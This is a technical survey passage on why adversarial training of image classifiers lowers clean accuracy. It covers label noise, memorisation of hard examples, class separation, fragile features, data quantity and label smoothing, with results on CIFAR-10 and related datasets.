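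They conclude that overfitting occurs only when the perturbation changes the true label probabilities, which random noise does not do. But adversarial perturbations also differ from random noise in other ways. An attack adds patterns that push a network towards particular classes, and a new network could overfit to these patterns even if people would still label the images the same way.

Robust overfitting also weakened at smaller radii and on higher-quality data, as the bound suggests. The high-quality images were those whose assigned label got the highest probability from a group of trained networks. These are also the easiest images for networks to learn, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ambiguous labels from the effect of images that are hard to learn.

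Another parallel with label noise appeared when adversarial training ran much longer, for more than 1,000 passes through the data. The robust test error of a fairly large network fell, rose and then fell again. A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose, while a small network's error kept falling. Ordinary training can produce the same three patterns, but the second fall often requires many wrong labels. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret robust overfitting as the middle phase, when error rises.

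### New labels for the perturbed images

Their remedy is to replace the inherited labels. They first train a network adversarially in the usual way, then train a second one on labels that combine the first network's probabilities with the one-hot label:

$$\text{new label}=\lambda\, f(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{one-hot label}.$$

The temperature T divides the first network's scores before the softmax, so a value above 1 makes its probabilities more even. The method picks the T and λ that best predict the labels of perturbed validation images. For CIFAR-10 these are T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. If the first network gives a perturbed dog probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for frog, the temperature changes them to about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Mixing in the one-hot label with λ = 0.8 then gives 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08.

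The table shows accuracy when robust test accuracy was highest during training ("peak") and at the end of training, with AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Labels | Robust, peak | Robust, end | Clean, peak | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one-hot | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% | 84.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | new | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% | 84.47% |
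| CIFAR-100 | one-hot | 24.79% | 19.75% | 57.33% | 57.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | new | 26.36% | 26.24% | 58.80% | 59.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | one-hot | 17.20% | 15.40% | 47.72% | 47.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | new | 18.29% | 18.39% | 47.46% | 47.56% |

The new labels almost eliminate robust overfitting and raise final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than seven points. With fixed settings from earlier work (T = 2 and λ = 0.5), final robust accuracy was 46.33%, so part of the gain comes from choosing the settings well.

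Clean accuracy changes much less. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, it is slightly lower with the new labels than with one-hot labels, and both are about ten points below the 95% that normally trained networks reach. The main benefit is that training no longer has to stop early to preserve robust accuracy. With one-hot labels, stopping early lowers clean accuracy by about two points. The method needs a second round of training, and according to the paper, the new labels may be inaccurate for individual images.

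### Labels that were wrong from the start

Some training labels are wrong even before the image is perturbed. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (*How benign is benign overfitting?*, 2020) found such errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and proved that fitting even a few of them can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

Their theorem concerns k balls of radius ρ that together contain a share c₁ of the data distribution. Each ball contains only one class and has a probability of at least c₂/k. Each training label is flipped with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

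$$m\ge\frac{k}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error of at least c₁ under attacks of radius 2ρ.

The chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled example is at most (1 − ηc₂/k)^m, which the condition on m keeps below δ/k. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled example. All other inputs in the ball are within 2ρ of that example, so an attacker can move any of them to it, and the classifier has learned the wrong label there.

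If 100 equally likely balls cover all the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.95. About 760 of those examples are mislabelled. Clean accuracy can still be almost perfect, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

The theorem applies only to tightly clustered data. CIFAR-10 images are not tightly clustered at a radius of 8/255, since hardly any test image is that close to a training image. A wrong label can still make a real network less robust, because it also affects the network's output beyond that radius. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to part of MNIST and trained networks normally, the error under attack rose much faster than the clean error.

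Adversarially trained networks fail to fit some of these labels. In another MNIST experiment, 15% of the training images (9,000) had random labels. A normally trained network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels, because about 8,100 of the random labels should be wrong if they were drawn evenly from the ten classes.

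An adversarially trained network misclassifies unusual images with correct labels, such as a rare kind of cat. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-50 classified 99.98% of the clean training images and 95.25% of the test images correctly. After adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, the figures were 86.03% and 81.62%. Dai and colleagues computed a minimum error of zero at this radius, so conflicts between training images do not explain the 14% of training images that the network got wrong.

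Sanyal and colleagues matched some test images that a robust network misclassified with very similar training images that it also got wrong. A normally trained network classified both images in each pair correctly. They also found that success on the training images that robust networks failed to fit depends unusually heavily on having seen those images. If a rare cat appears once in the training set and a similar one in the test set, a network that doesn't learn the first is likely to misclassify the second. Such errors lower clean accuracy even when no labels are wrong or conflicting, although the paper doesn't estimate how much of the total drop in accuracy they explain.

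### Hard examples and memorisation

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, study images that networks keep getting wrong during training. They begin with a linear classifier, where an example's difficulty depends on its distance from the decision boundary. An attack reduces this distance by ε. How strongly an example affects training depends on the probability that the classifier does not assign to the correct class. With ε = 1, an attack raises this probability from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example at distance 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy one at distance 5. The easy example's value grows by a larger factor, but the gap between the two values nearly doubles.

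The same pattern appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Average error on the 10,000 hardest images grew much larger as the perturbation radius increased, while error on the 10,000 easiest hardly changed. When the learning rate dropped halfway through training, the network began to fit the hard images under attack, and robust test accuracy started to fall.

They attribute this fall to memorisation, where the network fits an image using details that don't help with other images. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% robust accuracy on them, compared with 0% when they were left out of training. Part of this gap arises because the images were selected for being hard, but the easiest 5,000 remained largely predictable when left out.

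A simple model shows how memorisation can harm other images. Lee and colleagues give normal examples one reliable feature, with mean η for one class and −η for the other, and give hard examples a separate feature that is reliable only during training. After adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples, the weights on these two features have the ratio m to n. Their proof that robust accuracy falls with n relies on a nonzero offset in the classifier, but the offset is unnecessary if the attacker can change both features. With a standard deviation of 1, robust accuracy on normal examples is then

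$$\Phi\!\left(\eta-\varepsilon-\varepsilon\frac{n}{m}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For η = 2 and ε = 1, it falls from 84.1% without hard examples to 77.3% with one for every four normal ones. Clean accuracy on normal examples does not change. The memorised feature gives the attacker a second way to move the classifier's output.

Deleting the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Robust accuracy was measured under an attack comparable to AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. Deleting the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.27%. As more hard images were deleted, robust accuracy rose until about 20% of the training set was gone and then fell. The best share to delete depended on the radius.

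Difficulty-proportional label smoothing keeps the hard images but asks for less confidence in their labels. For the first 90 of 110 passes through the data, the method records how often the network misclassifies each unperturbed image. It rescales these counts to a difficulty s between 0 and 1, and then gives the correct class a target probability of

$$1-(1-\lambda)s,$$

with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. The easiest image keeps its one-hot label, and the hardest gets λ. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5, so an image with s = 0.4 has a target of 0.8 for its own class and about 0.022 for each of the other nine.

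| Dataset | Clean, one-hot | Clean, smoothed by difficulty | Robust, one-hot | Robust, smoothed by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.19% | 87.13% | 51.80% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.88% | 62.95% | 27.36% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 92.96% | 92.94% | 35.20% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 66.95% | 66.16% | 33.12% | 34.75% |

Robust accuracy rises on all four datasets, while clean accuracy changes by less than one point. Smoothing every CIFAR-10 label by the same average amount gave only 51.99% robust accuracy, so it matters which images get softer labels.

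### Label conflict or memorisation

Soft labels should help whether a perturbation has made an image ambiguous or the image is merely hard to learn. In the first case they are closer to the truth, and in the second they reduce the pressure to memorise the image. Better results with soft labels therefore don't show that the original labels were wrong.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which robust overfitting occurs even though every label is correct. Every example contains a clear signal of its class, surrounded by random noise, and the attack is too weak to erase the signal. The network cannot represent the signal in a few of the examples. These still have a high loss after the network has learned the others, so it fits them by memorising their noise. An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise, and robust error on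 new examples stays near 50% or higher, even for those whose signal the network has learned. Without the few unlearnable examples, robust error approaches zero.

The error also approaches zero if the unlearnable examples get labels of 50% for each class. These labels prevent the overfitting even though they are less accurate than the one-hot labels, since the true class is certain. The result relies on the assumption that the network cannot detect one signal, but it is enough to show that the success of soft labels does not always mean the original labels were noisy.

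Lee and Chung also looked for unlearnable images in CIFAR-10. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods, and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack when robust test accuracy peaked. There were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the large WideResNet-34-10. A larger network can therefore learn most of the images that a small one can't, which would be surprising if their labels were simply wrong. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a larger network can also memorise more wrong labels. When the researchers replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting worsened as the share of unlearnable images grew.

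Adding wrong labels on purpose can even reduce robust overfitting. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, flipped a random share of the labels in each training batch after generating the perturbed images. Final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 increased with the share of flipped labels, up to 30%, and higher shares made training unstable. This seems to contradict the label-noise explanation, but the flips were different each time. If a share r of the labels goes evenly to the other K − 1 classes, the average loss at an image is

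$$-(1-r)\log p_y-\frac{r}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne y}\log p_k,$$

which is the loss for a soft label. A network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same, but not one that keeps changing. The experiment is further evidence that soft labels limit memorisation, and it leaves open whether fixed label noise causes overfitting.

Small radii offer a better test because changing a photograph by two colour steps should rarely alter what it shows. At 2/255, difficulty-proportional smoothing still raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.04% to 84.51%. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training reached 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as with the 10,000 easiest, so most of the labels must be informative. Adversarial training at 2/255 reached only 45.47%, compared with 75.66% for the easiest images. Label changes are unlikely to explain such a large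 difference at this radius.

Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered robust accuracy at the end of training only slightly, from 46.07% to 45.67%, while deleting the images raised it to 48.81%. The correct labels evidently contributed almost nothing to robustness. This fits the memorisation account, but it would also happen if perturbation had already made the original labels useless.

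The evidence that label conflicts reduce clean accuracy is weaker. The random labels lowered clean accuracy from 86.82% to 82.31%, so the original labels of the hard images were helping. If conflicts among the 10,000 hardest images were the main cause of the loss, deleting those images should have recovered some clean accuracy, but it lowered it by another 2.5 points. Deletion also removes useful information, which could hide a benefit from removing conflicts. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the labels, and their final clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. However, their new labels came from a network with the same accuracy loss and may include some of its errors. A more direct test would be to train a network on perturbed training images labeled by people, which none of these studies did.

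## Why accuracy falls even when the balls are disjoint

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the balls around differently labelled CIFAR-10 images do not touch, yet adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. Conflicts between training images therefore cannot be the cause. If the classes themselves, and not just the training images, are far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss of accuracy must come from limits on what training can learn from the available data.

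### A perfect classifier built from distances

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proves that this classifier exists for any number of classes. Suppose that any two possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Let dist(x, C_i) be the distance from an input x to the nearest member of class i. The classifier picks the class with the smallest distance:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}(x,C_i).$$

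If we move a dog x by less than r, to x′, then x′ is less than r from the class of dogs. Every cat is at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality every cat is more than r from x′. The classifier therefore still outputs "dog". The same holds for every example of every class, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100% at any radius below r. At a radius of exactly r, the balls can touch, and a perturbed dog can then be equally far from both classes.

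The paper's proof also limits how abruptly the classifier's scores have to change. Each score is the distance to a class divided by r. A move changes that distance by at most the length of the move, so no score changes by more than 1/r per unit of distance, a property called local Lipschitzness. For an unperturbed dog, the dog score is 0 and all other scores are at least 2. A move of length r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than "dog". If all photographs were as far apart as the CIFAR-10 training images, r would be 0.106, and scores that change gradually would be enough.

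### What the theorem leaves out

The proof uses distances to the whole class, which includes every dog photograph that could occur, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of dogs. The theorem also doesn't establish that a neural network can represent this classifier or that training would find it.

In the same paper, networks trained with access to the test images reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 99.90%. A standard architecture is therefore flexible enough to classify these images both accurately and robustly, and robust self-training, which minimises the clean loss plus a weighted adversarial loss, can find suitable network weights. The experiment doesn't show that a network could do as well on images it has never seen, since these networks may have memorised the test set.

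Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that for two classes, a network with roughly N × d weights can correctly classify every point in the balls around N training examples in d dimensions. This holds if the radius is below a quarter of the class separation, and the count ignores constants and logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, N × d is about 154 million. But they also proved that low robust error on new examples can require a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even if a straight boundary separates the classes and the radius is tiny.

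This worst-case result shows only that some separated distributions are this hard. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required network size grows exponentially with k instead, and for photographs k is probably far below 3,072. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size explains low robust accuracy in practice. Their result is less informative about clean accuracy, because the hard cases include classes that a linear classifier could separate when there is no attack.

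### The nearest-neighbour classifier

Replacing each class in the distance classifier with its training examples gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each input the label of the closest training image. Hagai and Weiss (2024) used it in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* to test what separation guarantees. If training examples of different classes are at least d₀ apart in the ℓ2 norm, the classifier correctly classifies every training example under any perturbation smaller than d₀/2. The proof is the same as above, with each class replaced by a finite set of images.

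If a test image is more than δ further from the closest training image of another class than from the closest one of its own class, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than δ/2 changes its nearest-neighbour label. When the classes are separated, robust accuracy on test images approaches 100% as the training set grows, because every test image eventually has a very close neighbour of its own class. In 3,072 dimensions, this may take an impractical number of training images.

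Hagai and Weiss tried all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and chose the TRADES settings separately for each pair. The table shows averages at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Classifier | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Clean, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100.00% | 58.76% | 75.11% |
| TRADES, tuned settings | 74.64% | 73.36% | 92.71% |

Disjoint balls thus guarantee perfect robustness on the training images for a classifier that misclassifies a quarter of clean test images, compared with half for guessing. TRADES does worse on the training images but much better on new ones. To do well on test images, a classifier has to use patterns that the classes share, which separation does not provide.

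The nearest-neighbour classifier's reported robust accuracy on test images may be too high. On pairs of MNIST digits, Hagai and Weiss report 99.43% robust accuracy on training images at an ℓ2 radius of 8.4. Dai and colleagues computed that, at less than half this radius, every classifier fails on about 40% of images of the digits 1, 4 and 7. These results can't both be right, and a weak attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier would explain the discrepancy. The networks are also an uncertain baseline, since normal training averaged only 86.02% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pairs, less than TRADES. Neither problem affects the nearest-neighbour classifier's clean accuracy.

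### The generalisation gap

A generalisation gap is the difference between accuracy on training images and on test images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured it for a large network on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 100.00% on the training images and 93.81% on the test images with normal training, and 99.84% and 83.51% with adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points on the test images but by only 0.16 points on the training images. After adversarial training, robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was about 93% on the training images and 43.51% on the test images.

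These figures are strong evidence against label conflicts in the training set. Conflicts would keep the training loss high, but this network fitted nearly all its training images, even under attack. Accuracy fell only on new images.

In other experiments, however, the network failed to fit some of its training images. On SVHN, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points on the training images and 4.2 points on the test images, so most of the loss was already present in training. The SVHN balls are also disjoint, apart from a few faulty images, so the network could in principle have fitted the training labels. Similarly, the ResNet-50 of Sanyal and colleagues misclassified 14% of its CIFAR-10 training images after adversarial training.

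The researchers then tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to discourage the network from relying on any particular combination of them. They switched off half the units on SVHN and a fifth on CIFAR-10. The TRADES networks in the table were trained with a weight of 3 on the robustness penalty.

| Dataset | Training | Clean, without dropout | Clean, with dropout | Robust, without dropout | Robust, with dropout |
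|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Normal | 95.85% | 96.66% | 2.66% | 1.52% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.68% | 93.05% | 54.17% | 57.90% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 91.85% | 94.10% | 54.37% | 62.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 93.81% | 93.87% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.51% | 85.20% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.55% | 86.43% | 46.63% | 49.01% |

Dropout raised the clean accuracy of every robust network without any change to the balls or labels, so at least part of the loss comes from poor generalisation. On SVHN, it reduced the difference in clean accuracy between TRADES and normal training from 4.0 to about 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, a difference of more than seven points remained. Dropout also narrowed the gap between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.67 to 35.03 points, but mainly because robust training accuracy fell by about ten points. Each figure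 comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

The paper concludes that current training methods cause the trade-off. The dropout results support this for part of the lost accuracy, but they don't explain most of the loss on CIFAR-10.

### Fragile but predictive features

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to features that predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to change. In their construction, the first feature equals the label y (+1 or −1, equally likely) with probability p and −y otherwise. The d weak features are independent and normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

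The average of the d weak features has mean ηy and variance 1/d, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, this is 99.87%. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which lowers the accuracy to 0.13%. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so this attack can't change its sign. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without this attack.

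No classifier can combine the advantages of both. If its clean error is at most δ and the attacker's radius is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The attacker can reverse the weak features of the examples whose first feature is right, which make up a share p of the data. A perturbed example of class +1 then looks exactly like an unperturbed example of class −1 whose first feature is wrong, and the same holds with the classes swapped. Unperturbed examples whose first feature is wrong make up a share 1 − p of the data, and the classifier can mislabel at most a fraction δ/(1 − p) of them. It labels the perturbed examples correctly only where it mislabels these unperturbed ones, so the perturbed examples it labels correctly make up at most pδ/(1 − p) of the data. The same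 argument applies to examples whose first feature is wrong, with a smaller factor, and the two parts together stay within the bound.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* objects that the classes in this construction are not separated, because the first feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions have no outer limit. This is correct, and the theorem depends on the lack of separation. If p were 1, the first feature would separate the classes by a distance of 2, and the bound would rule nothing out. The proof works because perturbed examples of one class coincide with unperturbed examples of the other, so the construction is a case of overlap in the distribution.

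More data doesn't remove this kind of loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for mixtures of normal distributions, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a constant amount even with infinite data, except in a special case where accuracy doesn't fall.

Suppose one feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is the better predictor, but the best classifier on clean data uses both and reaches 98.7% accuracy. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can cancel the second feature's mean, so the most robust classifier ignores that feature. Its clean accuracy is 84.1%, regardless of the number of training examples.

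Adversarial training can also lower accuracy by discouraging the use of fragile features, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. A network may depend on these features because robust ones are harder to learn from the available images. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of this in linear classifiers for MNIST. Normal training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Normal training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Training in that last experiment used no perturbation balls, so label conflicts cannot explain its result. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still listed conflicting distributions and fragile features as the main explanations for the loss of accuracy.

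### How the amount of data matters

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) gives an example in which there is no label noise, the balls don't overlap, and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy exists. The first of d features is g/2 for one class and −g/2 for the other, so the classes are g apart. The remaining features are random noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than g/2. The training set has fewer than d examples, and training finds the linear classifier with the largest margin.

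Adversarial training at radius ε is equivalent to normal training on examples that have moved ε closer to the boundary. This reduces the useful difference in the first feature from g to g − 2ε but leaves the noise unchanged. With so few examples, the noise features also separate the training set, and the classifier gives them more weight as the first feature shrinks. Its clean error is approximately

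$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(g/2-\varepsilon)\,(g/2)}{\sigma^2\sqrt{(d-1)/n}}\right),$$

where n is the number of training examples. For d = 1,000, n = 50, g = 12 and σ = 1, the clean error is practically zero with normal training and about 2% with adversarial training at ε = 4.5. The error under attack rises from about 2% to about 30%, so adversarial training fails at its own objective.

Adversarial training on small samples of CIFAR-10 increased the error under an attack that blacks out a 2 × 2 square, while training on large samples reduced it. On photographs of birds with adversarial lighting, adversarial training was harmful when the training set had fewer than about 200 images. Both attacks act directly on the object that defines the class, whereas small ℓ∞ perturbations of all pixels may affect it only slightly. The result therefore shows that scarce data can reduce accuracy even when the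 balls don't overlap, but not that this happens with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255.

Separating the classes by more than the attack radius requires can reduce the amount of training data needed. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes that a linear classifier can separate robustly. With n training examples in d dimensions, if the margin is barely larger than the radius, the robust error on new examples can be of order d/n, even when the clean error is of order 1/n. If the margin exceeds the radius by γ, a suitable algorithm reaches a robust error of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. This bound does not depend on d. The guarantee does not apply to CIFAR-10 because linear classifiers do poorly on it, even though its images are much farther apart than the radius requires.

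When the attacker is strong, more training data can lower accuracy. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021) place N pairs of points along a line, with one point of each pair at height μ and the other, of the opposite class, at height −μ. The classifier's boundary between the two classes stays at height 0 except where training moves it.

If ε is above 2μ, each ball contains the opposite point. A single training example then pushes the boundary past its partner, which the classifier gets wrong from then on. Pairs without a training example remain correct, so the expected clean error is

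$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)^n\Big].$$

With ten pairs, the clean error is 5% after one example and about 33% after ten. But if ε is below 2μ, the clean error is zero for any amount of data, even when ε is between μ and 2μ and the balls overlap. In this model, the harm from more data comes from containment, so it is a consequence of overlap.

Their second model uses normally distributed classes and a linear loss. With a single feature, the adversarially trained classifier uses the feature only if the average of feature value times label in the training data is more than ε from zero. Suppose the true average is 1, the standard deviation is 2 and ε is 1.2. In a small sample, the average often exceeds 1.2 by chance. The probability that the classifier uses the feature in the right direction is 31% with 25 examples and only 2% with 400. More data always helps when ε is small, but if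 ε is slightly below the true average, the loss can fall, rise and fall again as data accumulate.

Real images show parts of both patterns. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training fell behind normal training in clean accuracy only as the training set grew, the opposite of what a simple shortage of data predicts. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained a network on 300 million extra images, and its clean accuracy nearly matched a normal network's. The gap may first grow and then shrink as data increases, but these experiments used different networks, so they don't establish that a single network would show both trends.

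### An attack that aims at the wrong quantity

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the loss function in the inner search. PGD searches for the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy, which may not cause an error. Suppose one perturbation of a dog gives probabilities of 0.34 for dog, 0.33 for cat and 0.33 for frog, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first has the higher loss, 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second changes the prediction. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first, so the model is not trained on the perturbation that causes the error.

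This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss rises exactly when the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's. With more than two classes, Robey and colleagues search separately for each wrong class, maximising that class's score minus the correct class's score, and train on the perturbation with the largest difference. They still update the weights using cross-entropy, which is a valid upper bound for the trainer to minimise.

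The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255. "Best" is the checkpoint with the best validation result, and "last" is the one from the end of training. Robust accuracy is measured with the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Attack during training | Clean, best | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.71% | 83.21% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
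| Score difference, 5 steps | 87.02% | 86.67% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| Score difference, 10 steps | 85.37% | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| Score difference, 20 steps | 82.11% | 81.72% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps, the new attack gains about 1.7 points of clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy, and it almost eliminates robust overfitting. The balls and labels are the same for both attacks, so the attack's objective contributes to the loss of accuracy. But the trade-off remains. More steps still raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, and all four networks have clean accuracy well below the roughly 95% that normal training reaches. The new attack also takes more computation because it runs nine searches per image instead of one.

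### How far the best robust boundary moves

The explanations so far concern finite data, particular networks and the training procedure. In October 2026, Morris and colleagues published a theorem about the loss that remains without those limits. As described earlier, the classifier with the lowest error under attack stays within a constant times √ε of the Bayes classifier, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. This holds in any bounded part of the input space, provided that:

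- there are two classes, and the classifier can be any division of the input space;
- the classifier exactly minimises the error rate under attack for the true distribution;
- the class densities are continuous and change at a limited rate near the Bayes boundary, and no part of the space is empty of data;
- near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from it;
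- the Bayes boundary may have corners but no sharper irregularities, and for the bound of order ε it must be smooth in a sense that depends on the norm.

Suppose, as in the proof, that the robust classifier labels a point "cat" at a distance D inside the region where dogs are more common. Relabelling a ball of radius r around that point as "dog" makes the dogs in the ball safe from attack. It also exposes cats within r + 2ε of the point, a ball with about 1 + 2εd/r times the volume in d dimensions. Dogs outnumber cats at the point by an amount proportional to D, so the relabelling lowers the error if D is large compared with εd/r.

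The best robust classifier cannot be improved in this way, which limits D. Near a corner, the ball has to fit between the point and the boundary, so r is about D/2 and D is at most of order √(dε). Along a smooth boundary, r can stay fixed as ε shrinks, and D is at most of order dε.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose dogs follow a normal distribution around −2 and cats one around 2, both with standard deviation 1, and 80% of examples are dogs. The Bayes boundary is at 0.347, and at ε = 0.5 the best robust boundary shifts to 0.462. Clean accuracy falls only from 98.26% to 98.21%. Dogs and cats are almost equally common near the Bayes boundary, so the small shift adds almost as many errors on cats as it removes on dogs. In general, moving the boundary a small distance s from the Bayes boundary raises clean error in proportion to s².

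This theorem complements the existence theorem. If there is a gap between the classes, a classifier can be robust up to half the gap without losing accuracy, and if there is none, the loss is small for small ε. How small ε must be depends on the constants. In the earlier two-feature example, ε = 0.1 is twice the standard deviation of the fragile feature, and clean accuracy falls by more than 14 points. For a smooth boundary, the constant also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

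The finite-data version of the theorem needs at least on the order of ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is about 10^6,900, ignoring constants, so the theorem gives no guarantee for networks trained on real datasets.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different response to a change in the experiment while the radius stays fixed:

| Cause | Observation that would support it |
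|---|---|
| Overlap between training balls | The computed minimum training loss is above zero, and networks of any size stay above it |
| Overlap in the distribution | The clean-accuracy gap levels off above zero as both data and network size grow |
| Too little data | The gap shrinks as the number of training images grows |
| Too small a network | Robust training accuracy is low although the balls are disjoint, and larger networks raise it |
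| Fragile features | Normal training on robust features alone loses a similar amount of accuracy |
| Mismatched attack objective | A different objective recovers clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy |

The first row doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, since the minimum training loss is zero for the stored images. Dropout and the changed attack objective each recovered between one and two points of clean accuracy after ordinary adversarial training. The largest improvement came with the 300 million extra images. Adding images can create new overlaps but never removes existing ones, so a smaller gap is evidence against conflicts in the training set as the main cause. That network was also much larger than earlier ones. To separate the effects of data and size, researchers would have to add images while keeping the network fixed, enlarge the network while keeping the images fixed, and train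 a normal network alongside each robust one.

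## Label smoothing and labels from a teacher model

Label smoothing keeps the radius and changes only the labels. It takes a fixed share α of the probability away from the one-hot label and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

$$\tilde y_k=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets a target of 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. Even at α = 0.9, the labelled class still has the highest target, 0.19 against 0.09.

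With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as the score of the labelled class pulls away from the others. Smoothing sets a best size for that gap. If M_k is the labelled class's score minus the score of class k, the smoothed loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{-M_k}\Big)+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k\ne y}M_k.$$

The first term is the one-hot loss, and the second grows with the gaps. For ten classes, the two balance at a gap of about 4.5 for α = 0.1 and 0.75 for α = 0.9. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that trained networks come close to these gaps. The networks' scores ran from about −5 to 15 with one-hot labels, from −0.55 to 4.5 with α = 0.1, and from −0.08 to 0.7 with α = 0.9.

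### Two conflicting examples

Suppose the balls around a dog and a cat share an input, there are only two classes, and α = 0.1. At that input, the dog's target is 95% dog and the cat's is 5% dog. If the classifier fits the dog's target exactly, the cat's loss is about 2.85. With one-hot labels, doing so would make the cat's loss infinite. Cross-entropy is still unbounded with smoothed labels, but raising the predicted probability of either class above 95% increases the loss for both examples.

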